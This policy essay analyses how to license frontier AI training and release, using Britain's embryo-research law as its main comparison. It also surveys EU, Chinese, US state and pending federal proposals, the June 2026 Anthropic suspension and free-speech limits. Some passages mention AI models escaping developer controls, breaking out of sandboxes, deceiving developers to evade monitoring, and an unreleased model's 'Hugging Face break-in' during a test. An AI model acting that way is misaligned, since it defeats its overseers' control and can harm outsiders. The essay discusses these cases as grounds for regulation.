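Inspections and penalties work only as well as the legal definitions behind them, and AI developers change the technology those definitions describe every few months. The 1990 Act on embryo research also went out of date, as scientists learned to make embryos, and things that resemble embryos, in ways its wording did not clearly cover. This happened even though Parliament seems to have had an easier task with embryo research, because human embryos develop today as they did in 1990.

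### Cloning and the meaning of "embryo"

The Act originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, began without fertilisation. Her makers used cell nuclear replacement, in which a scientist replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of a body cell, which holds nearly all the donor animal's DNA. The egg can then start dividing as an embryo does.

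Parliament outlawed one method of cloning and thought it had dealt with cloning altogether. Section 3(3)(d) barred the HFEA from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell. *Never mind the law on cloning*, from the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, explains that the ban did not strictly apply to the Dolly method, which puts the new nucleus into an egg.

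In 1997 the government's lawyers advised that the Act covered cloned embryos, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard (2001). Bruno Quintavalle, a ProLife Alliance campaigner who opposed embryo research, asked the High Court to rule that it did not, and he won on 15 November 2001. The ruling left human cloning unregulated. Anyone could make a cloned embryo without a licence, and nothing in the Act stopped them from placing it in a woman. Eleven days later the House of Lords was debating an emergency bill, and by 4 December it was a crime to place an embryo in a woman unless it had been created by fertilisation.

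Quintavalle then lost in both higher courts, as the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report* records. In March 2003 five judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the words about fertilisation set when legal control began and did not limit how an embryo could be created. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, because it did not know they were possible. Lord Steyn added in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003) that courts should generally treat a statute as "always speaking", which lets them apply its meaning to present-day conditions. The HFEA licensed the first British research on cloned embryos in 2004.

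PET's *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, which criticises the ruling, disputes Lord Bingham's account of the history. The Warnock report had described nuclear replacement in 1984, so Parliament may have known more than he supposed when it chose its words. That is a fair criticism of his reasoning, but the critic's reading would have left cloned embryos outside every control in the Act, which Parliament can hardly have wanted.

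In 2005, the same court also upheld the HFEA's power to license tests that would let parents choose an embryo whose tissue matched a sick child's. According to PET's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*, the judges thought Parliament had created a regulator so that somebody could make informed and fairly quick decisions as technology developed.

An American AI regulator could not count on such help. Courts traditionally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, American judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, even if they still respect its technical predictions. A compute threshold has the same weakness as the 1990 definition, because it identifies dangerous models by one way of making them. A developer that reached the same capability by distillation or merging would have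 a good argument that the threshold did not cover its model.

### The amendments of 2008 and 2015

The UK government announced a review of the Act in January 2004, partly, it said, because of new procedures and technologies. Parliament passed the amendments in November 2008, and most took effect in October 2009, nearly six years after the announcement.

The new definition covers any live human embryo, including an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo", so it depends on the result and no longer on the method. Ministers also gained the power to add to the definition by regulations, with the approval of both Houses, if science makes that necessary.

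Parliament used a similar power for mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from their mother, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. Doctors can avoid passing on the faults by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The treatment needed an exception to the ban on placing an embryo with altered DNA in a woman, and the Commons approved regulations making one in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128. The HFEA licensed the first clinic in 2017, and doctors announced the first eight births in 2025.

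Regulations were much quicker than a new act would have been, and elected politicians still voted on the moral question. But the drafters repeated the old mistake on a smaller scale by permitting only two named techniques. The HFEA's 2022 discussion paper *The regulation of scientific developments* points out that a later technique, such as polar body transfer, would be unlawful even if it worked better. The HFEA would prefer an act that set out principles and left the choice of techniques to the regulator. This seems right for a third technique with the same aim, but a new aim, such as altering a child's intelligence, should go back to Parliament.

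### Embryo models

Since 2021 researchers have made structures from human stem cells that imitate part or all of an early embryo. *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures* (Cave, 2025) describes some that copy the whole embryo in its first week and others that copy a single region. One kind resembles the developing spine and muscles at about day 28, twice as long as the law lets a real embryo develop. Researchers use these structures to study miscarriage, among other things. So far, the more complete models have stopped developing after a few days.

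British law does not generally treat stem-cell-based embryo models as embryos, so nobody needs an HFEA licence to make one, and the fourteen-day rule does not apply. Researchers follow a voluntary code of practice that a group in Cambridge developed with PET in 2024. Danielle Hamm, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, warns in PoliticsHome's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* that a minister or court might suddenly decide that the models are embryos. Such an interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia.

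The 2008 definition makes such a surprise more likely. A definition based on results covers methods that nobody has thought of, but a scientist may not know whether an embryo model meets it. The most direct test would be to see whether the model could develop in a womb, which no ethics committee would allow. Cave accepts that it is hard to predict when a model becomes a replica, but argues that the law could still regulate some replicas separately from embryos. An AI statute that covered any model "capable of" a listed harm would put developers in a similar position, although they could run many of the tests.

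Hamm wants Parliament to distinguish the models from embryos, ban implanting the models for reproduction, and set up a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox permits new work on a small scale under close supervision, so that the regulator can learn what rules it needs. The HFEA likes the idea for new fertility treatments, but warns that it would take more staff time and might expose more patients to risk.

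The HFEA made fifteen proposals for reform in HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023), including changes to help the Act cope with new science. The government has answered slowly:

- In July 2024 a minister met the HFEA's chair and asked for the key issues to be prioritised, according to Parallel Parliament's *Fertility* (2025).
- In January 2026 the government was still "continuing to engage" with the HFEA (Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026)).
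- In June 2026 Baroness Blake told the Lords that there was no time to amend the Act in that session of Parliament, though ministers were considering options (Hansard (2026)).

By 2026 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) had narrowed its requests. *House of Lords debate* (2026), its briefing for peers, asks for a duty to protect patients, power over online clinics, and the power to impose fines, but no longer has a heading for new science.

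The biology that legislators had to regulate therefore did change, but slowly. The uncertainty over cloning lasted from 1997 to 2003 and seems to have done little harm, because human cloning was very difficult and few people wanted to attempt it. By contrast, several of the world's richest companies are competing to build the next frontier model.

### How fast AI is changing

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by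 up to 20%.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period. METR's January figures give 89 days for models since 2024, but 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Britain's AISI, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires 80% success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

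These differences matter a great deal to anyone drafting a law. Most of the SAFE draft, the House proposal for bounds on AI's growth, would take effect 18 months after it passed. With a doubling every four months, that delay holds 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, and time horizons would grow by a factor of

2⁴·⁵ ≈ 23

The table compares this with METR's faster and slower estimates. The last column starts from a horizon of 16 hours and assumes a 40-hour week.

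| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2.8 | 7 times | About 3 working weeks |
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23 times | About 9 working weeks |
| 89 days | 6.2 | 71 times | About 28 working weeks |

The figures in the last column are arithmetic rather than forecasts. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its limit lies. METR can add longer tasks, but it then has to find experts to spend days or weeks on each one to measure how long a person takes.

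A longer horizon also does not necessarily make a model more dangerous. A model that fails half the time may be useless for work where mistakes have serious consequences, and tasks that a computer can score are tidier than most real jobs. The trend could also slow. But even in the slowest row, a regulator would be applying rules written for models that can do two days' work to models that can do nearly three weeks' work. A statute should not name a particular test as its trigger, because models may exceed what the test can measure before the law takes effect.

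### Changing definitions and thresholds by regulation

Legislators usually keep a statute current by putting the details in regulations, which ministers or agencies can change without a new act. Britain is updating its definition of gene therapy this way. The current definition, which dates from 2007, requires a product to be biological in origin, so it excludes synthetic genetic material that does the same job. In November 2026 the government confirmed that it would extend the definition to such products and to genome editing (Delange, *UK to update regulatory definition of gene therapy medicines*, 2026). It had opened a six-week consultation in May, and 40 of the 48 responses supported the change (News Anyway, *Government confirms wider UK gene therapy definition covering synthetic and gene-edited medicines*, 2026).

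The government took nearly two decades to start, then about six months to decide. A power to update rules does little unless someone is required to use it. The proposal does protect companies' existing plans, since medicines already licensed will not need reclassification.

Legislatures can make regulations faster by giving up some control. Under Britain's affirmative procedure, both Houses usually have to approve regulations before they take effect. Under the negative procedure, regulations stand unless either House objects, which rarely happens. Mondaq's *Broad Changes To MHRA Proposed Under UK Health Bill* reports that the government wants to move some rules on medicines and medical devices from the affirmative to the negative procedure. The negative procedure is reasonable for technical standards, but less so for a change that would make lawful work a crime.

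An AI statute could set a range for its compute threshold, perhaps from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and let the regulator move the threshold within it. Moving it outside the range would need a vote of the legislature. Developers should get notice before the threshold falls. A run that was lawful when it began should not become criminal halfway through, although the regulator could still stop it if it proved dangerous. The regulator should have to publish a decision on the threshold every six months, even if it keeps the same figure, because it might otherwise put off an unpopular change indefinitely.

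### Codes of practice and broad principles

A code of practice is easier to change than regulations. The 1990 Act requires the HFEA to maintain one, which the health secretary approves and lays before Parliament. The HFEA had published the ninth edition by 2019, while Parliament had substantially revised the Act only once. Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but the HFEA takes it into account when deciding whether someone has broken a licence condition. This gives the regulator flexibility, but clinics cannot be sure how much weight it will give any one paragraph.

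*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of frontier AI begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, and make them more specific over time. Detailed rules are more certain and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow their wording rather than their purpose. The proposal assumes, among other things, that officials can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. It also depends on close supervision, because developers' interests differ from the public's. Without enough expert staff, a regulator would mostly have to accept each company's own interpretation of the principles.

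Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks among US senators about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty could apply to training methods that don't exist yet. But a company might not learn what counted as "reasonable" until officials had decided that its steps were inadequate.

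Judgements under broad standards can also vary between inspectors. Lord Winston, a fertility doctor, told the Lords in June 2026 that HFEA inspectors had once called his laboratory the best they had visited. A year later, he said, different inspectors condemned it, although nothing the first group had praised had changed. His account is one side of an old dispute, but it shows why companies want written rules.

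An AI statute can use both precise rules and principles. A precise rule should settle who needs a licence, because training without one would be a crime. Principles suit the conditions of the licence, where the regulator can discuss with the developer what each condition requires and publish its interpretation for others to follow.

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

A legislature can force itself to reconsider a law by making it expire. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House draft that would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date works well there because the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing.

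An expiry date would be dangerous for a licensing requirement, which would disappear if the legislature failed to renew it. From 2007 the United States required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists under security plans that the government approved. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but a single senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed. Inspectors could no longer enforce the plans. If an AI law contains expiry dates, they should apply to exemptions and lenient thresholds, so that a deadlocked legislature leaves the stricter rule in place.

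A compulsory review is safer, because the law stays in force during the review. Australia banned all human cloning in 2002 and required an independent review within three years. The reviewers recommended allowing cloned embryos for research. The government rejected the idea, but Parliament accepted it in 2006, by two votes in the Senate. The review gave supporters of change a report and an occasion to press for a vote, though it did not compel anyone to change the law. The HFEA's 2023 proposals have had no such review deadline to support them.

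Three years would be too long for AI, since that is enough time for nine doublings at four months each. A yearly review would be better, with the legislature required to vote on the review's recommendations within, say, ninety days. But more frequent votes would give companies more chances to lobby for weaker limits.

### Voluntary bodies and emergency powers

A profession can write its own rules before legislators act, as British embryologists did through their voluntary authority of 1985 and again with the code for embryo models. Such bodies can act quickly because their members understand the work. But they bind only those who join, and the people who write the rules often have to follow them too. A voluntary scheme that seems to work may also remove the pressure for a statute. For AI, a legislature could give such a code legal force for a fixed period, such as a year, while the regulator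 wrote its replacement.

Emergency powers deal with dangers that appear too suddenly for the rules to be changed first. The cloning act of 2001 became law less than three weeks after the court's ruling, but its aim was simple and almost everyone shared it. An AI regulator may have only hours to act if a model is spreading to other computers, so the statute has to grant emergency powers in advance.

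Officials could easily misuse that power. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Months earlier, it had banned the company from the Pentagon. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department halt a model only with a federal judge's approval, and only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making suspensions difficult, but requiring a judge's approval would help protect any developer whose politics displeased the White House.

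The draft's list of causes is harder to defend because it covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's controls. In 1990 Parliament similarly banned only the kind of cloning it knew about, and scientists later found another. The draft would be better if it specified the size of the harm and left the cause open. The regulator could issue the order alone, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it.

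## What existing law permits and what pending bills would require

None of the main countries that develop frontier AI requires a licence to train a model. In early December 2026, Calder, the invented company from earlier sections, could lawfully begin its run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States, and no authority could refuse to let it start. Calder would have to give several authorities information about the model, and some of them could act against the model later.

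### Europe and Asia

If Calder planned to sell the model in the European Union, it would have to notify the European Commission, possibly while the model was still training. The Commission could not use that notice to delay the run, because Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market.

The Commission's powers mostly begin when the model goes on sale. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. Article 93 lets it request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. They might not cover a model that Calder used only among its own engineers, because the Act's preamble suggests that purely internal use does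 not usually count as putting a model on the market.

China comes closer to requiring a licence for release. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the government. In practice, officials can delay a service's release until they are satisfied. Much of this control concerns political content, and the rules don't cover companies that develop models without offering them to the public. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models but doesn't require them to get permission to train.

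In Britain, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is still only a proposal.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. California can therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model, but SB 53 gives the state no power to forbid its use.

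The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing a licence, and the state could have sued afterwards. The governor signed the bill after lawmakers agreed to replace the ban with duties much like California's. New York's duties take effect in January 2027.

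An Illinois law, SB 315, requires third-party audits of whether the largest developers follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, which suggests they did not expect it to burden them much. An auditor can catch a company violating its own policy, but a company whose policy requires very little would pass.

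Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count harm as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident. Smaller crimes that thousands of people committed with a model's help might not qualify. Both laws also treat a model's deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a reportable incident. A federal draft from June 2026 left out this category.

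Even reporting duties have met resistance. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

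In November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A state could probably license training on its own territory, unless Congress overrode it. But Calder could then move the run to another state, so a state would have more influence by setting conditions for selling the model to its residents. The Supreme Court upheld a rule of that kind in 2023, California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever the farm was.

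### Voluntary federal review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed at the beginning of June 2026, invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article by two members of Congress, describes the order as a call for voluntary participation. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. A president could hardly impose a general licensing requirement by order without a statute authorising it.

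The White House kept adding to the voluntary system in July, when it sent draft standards to the leading AI companies for comment, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It also considered a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Most brokerages that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can expel them, so a compulsory body of this kind for AI would amount to licensing by an organisation outside the government.

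In September Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors (WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). A White House task force on superintelligence later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors. A company that missed the deadline would break a public promise to the president, but the accord itself carries no legal penalty.

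### The June suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, less than two weeks after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology leave the country. The department can impose that requirement on a single company by writing to it, without making a general rule. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. AI companies sell access to their models worldwide and employ many foreign researchers, so a company may be unable to obey such a restriction without switching the restricted model off for everybody.

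It is less clear that export law fits this use. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model's parameters stay in the data centre. The department's export bureau had long advised that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not, by itself, an export of that software. The government could reply that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That argument might justify blocking those answers, but it would be a weaker reason to block the whole model. The suspension lasted eighteen days, which was too short for the higher courts to settle the point.

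For Anthropic's customers, the controls worked much like a licence suspension, because the company could not keep offering the models until the government agreed. But Anthropic had none of the protections that a good licensing statute would provide. Congress had not said how safe a model must be, or what evidence would show it. Under ordinary export rules, a company appeals to a senior official in the same department, whereas an HFEA licence holder can go to a separate appeals committee. The controls also came after Anthropic had trained both models and did not address the training of a successor, so the department had in effect found a power to recall a model but not to license a training run.

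The episode may have changed how other developers behave. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for eighteen days has good reason to seek officials' approval before a release, even if the order describes review as voluntary. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That is a journalists' judgement with no basis in law, but it seems a fair description of the pressure on developers.

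The advantage of an informal veto is that officials can use it immediately against a danger Congress did not foresee. Its main fault is that nobody outside the government can tell what would satisfy those officials. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military work, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether safety was the only reason for the suspension. A statute would give developers clearer duties and limit what officials could demand of them.

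### How the bills differ

Proposals in Congress range from shutdown powers to full approval of each model. The table leaves out the Sanders-Casar bill, the only one of the main proposals that would require permission to develop the most advanced models after an initial pause.

| Proposal | What it controls | Who decides, and on what evidence | What happens without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, using private verifiers' findings | The developer must wait |
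| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal use and release | Government evaluators test the model against federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The model must still meet the standards, but needs no separate approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Nothing in advance, though the government can block a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary, using private verifiers' reports | The developer may go ahead |
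| American AI Security Act | Release | A federal review lasting thirty days, which officials can extend once | The developer may release the model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Deployment | The Department of Energy, using its own and outside tests | The developer may deploy if it has met its duty to take part |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems already on sale | The Department of Homeland Security, using incident reports | The system keeps running |
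| Jayapal's charter framework | Operating an AI company, and release of high-risk systems | Congress or a new authority for the company, and federal tests for the system | The company may not operate, or may not release the system |
| Anthropic's October draft | Models that pose an imminent danger | The Commerce Department, with a federal judge's approval | The model stays available |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest licensing bill in the group. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" for advanced models, although it would require a licence for release, not training. A developer could therefore train a model and use it internally without approval. The requirement would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

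The SAFE AI Act draft would come closer to covering that accident because it would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use. But a developer has to run a model to test it, and may also let the model act during reinforcement learning. Neither step is clearly "deployment". An on-site evaluator might notice a weak sandbox, but the draft would be stronger if it also required permission before a model first used tools in training. The draft's limits on the rate of growth could in principle cover some of that work.

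The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. Liability would complement approval, because a company that had satisfied the regulator would still have a reason to prevent harm the tests had missed. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the government could also impose civil penalties and could use emergency powers against models that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules.

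The FRONTIER Act would require less. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the July version, calls it a "visibility bill" and describes its three tiers. Any developer that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information and report incidents. A developer that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only the largest developers would have to hire the private verifiers. According to Hashim and colleagues, a November revision added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself but still set no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers would therefore have no federal minimum to judge a model against.

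### Taking a test and having to pass it

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* in September 2025. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would bar a system from the market until it met safety criteria. The Department of Energy would run the tests, which would include attempts to find a model's weaknesses and third-party evaluations.

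The operative wording appears to be weaker than that description. It forbids developers from deploying a model unless they have taken part in the testing programme and handed over the material the department requested, but it does not clearly require the model to pass. The purpose clause in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) supports this reading, because it presents the programme as a way to give Congress data for later oversight.

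A requirement to submit a model for testing is much easier to enact than a requirement to pass, because officials do not have to agree on a passing mark. It also gives the government access to models that companies might otherwise withhold. But if the department found that Calder's model could reliably break out of its sandbox, and Calder had cooperated fully, the department would need some other power to stop the release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, from July 2026, would also set up testing before deployment. Any bill of this type should specify which test results would block deployment.

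### What happens when the time runs out

The American AI Security Act would give the government thirty days to review a model, with one extension. If officials had not finished by then, the developer could release the model. The quality of the review would therefore depend on staffing. The earlier assumption of ten specialists working for three months comes to about 900 person-days per review. Doing that work in thirty days would require thirty specialists, or ninety if three companies submitted models in the same week.

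Default approval also lets a company take advantage of the review deadline. It could submit a model when the agency is busy, or supply more material than anyone could read in time. The American rule on new medicines that Congress ended in 1962 had the same weakness. The bill would be safer if the default applied only to minor updates, or if a model released without a finished review had to stay on the developer's own machines, where the government could still have it switched off.

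The MONITOR Act has the opposite default, so a slow regulator would harm developers and their customers instead. A wait with no firm time limit could also be unconstitutional for some kinds of release, as the next part on free speech explains.

### Shutdown powers

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher penalty would be a serious expense for Calder, whose chips would cost $4.8 million a day, but Calder might treat the lower one as another running cost.

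The bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) appears to have large gaps. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it, however dangerous it was. If developers replace their models every few months, a model might go out of use before the law applied to it.

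The bill also excludes systems that the company does not offer to anyone else and incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model in a structured test. Both exclusions would apparently have applied to the break-in. The sponsors could fix these gaps by basing coverage on training cost alone and by including any test that affects outsiders.

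Anthropic's October draft would let officials halt a model only with a judge's approval. Hashim (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. His argument is strong if the export controls of June 2026 were lawful, because the department did not need a judge's approval to impose them. If they were unlawful, the draft would give the government a power it does not currently have.

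Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on 30 November that covers the training stage, which most of the bills omit. According to Common Dreams, it includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block models that fail independent tests. But an assessment before training works as a licence only if someone can reject it, and the blocking authority seems to apply to the finished model.

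### Charters for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would license the company instead. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new National AI Charter Authority. Each charter would come up for renewal after ten years. Executives would certify the company's compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release.

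Licensing the company usefully covers experiments and security as well as products. But a ten-year term is far too long for a technology whose abilities have been doubling every few months, so most of the protection would have to come from the certificates and the separate approval of each system.

The framework also goes well beyond safety. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would include a union representative. Those may be good policies, but they would give the people granting charters many more reasons to refuse one. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it could cover a hospital software firm or leave out a chip maker that also trains models.

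Having Congress vote on individual companies would be worse. American states once passed a separate law to create each corporation, but they moved to general rules in the nineteenth century, partly because of bribery and favouritism. A billion-dollar AI company would have a strong incentive to lobby for its own charter and against its competitors'.

### Where the bills stand

None of the federal proposals has become law, and most are at a very early stage.

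- **MONITOR Act:** Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service.
- **SAFE AI Act:** Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service), and have not introduced it. A Senate bill with the same short name, listed in AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026), concerns the government's own use of AI models.
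- **FRONTIER Act:** The July version, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Representative Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, had not formally joined Representative Lori Trahan's revision by early December.
- **AI Kill Switch Act:** H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu wanted a vote before the end of the year.
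- **Charter framework and Anthropic's draft:** Neither was an introduced bill.

The Congress that began in January 2025 ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, which is about 31 and 11 more than Democrats will have.

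A veto is a real possibility, since Trump said in September that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Republican leaders were still negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, over a bill that would let government auditors test models and might let the government block some of them, though those decisions could be challenged in federal court. The bill would also override some state laws. The newer Democratic versions would leave stronger state laws in place, which makes them more attractive to safety advocates but may make Republican votes harder to win.

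### Free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. Companies would probably argue that requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint, and they have some support. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged a rule that required him to obtain an export licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel decided that the rule violated the First Amendment, partly because it gave officials so much discretion. That decision is not a binding precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before it could do so.

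The government would rely on a different line of cases. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that computer code can be speech, but held that Congress could regulate what the code did when it ran. A frontier model's ability to break into computers is a function of this kind. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected.

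The First Amendment risk to a licensing law depends heavily on which stage the law controls. A licence to train would probably survive a challenge, because it regulates the operation of machines inside a data centre and the government can justify it by the danger of theft or escape, without reference to the model's output. A ban on publishing an open-weight model would be more exposed, because publication looks much more like Bernstein's case. Conditions restricting the opinions in a model's output would be the most vulnerable, and a safety regulator doesn't need them.

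If a court treated releasing a model as speech, it would probably look to *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must decide within a short, fixed period or go to court, that the court must rule promptly, and that the censor must prove its case. Applying these rules to AI would remove much of what distinguishes a licence, because the government would have to show that the model was dangerous. The MONITOR Act's default delay would then need a deadline, after which officials would have to ask a judge to extend the delay. That is a better compromise than releasing a model automatically when a review is unfinished.

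### Delegation of power

Congress can let an agency write detailed rules only if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking such a principle only in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in June 2025. A law that required the regulator to refuse a licence where a model posed an unacceptable risk of specified catastrophic harm would very likely meet the test. Several justices want a stricter one, however, so a law that merely required officials to make AI "safe" would run an unnecessary risk of being struck down.

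One of the statutes the Supreme Court struck down in 1935 let the president approve codes of conduct that industries had written for themselves. Congress should therefore be careful about giving legal force to safety standards drafted by the leading AI companies. Private verifiers raise a related difficulty, but courts generally allow a private body to advise an agency if the agency supervises it and makes the final decision. The MONITOR and FRONTIER approaches are easier to defend in court if a public official can reject a verifier's findings.

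A separate rule, the major questions doctrine, prevents agencies from claiming sweeping new powers under old or vague laws. In 2022 the Supreme Court used it to limit how the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate power stations. A president who tried to use export law to create a general licensing system for AI would invite the same objection, although courts often defer more to the government on national security. Congress can avoid this problem by stating in a new statute that the regulator may license training, rather than leaving the regulator to infer that power from a duty to set standards.

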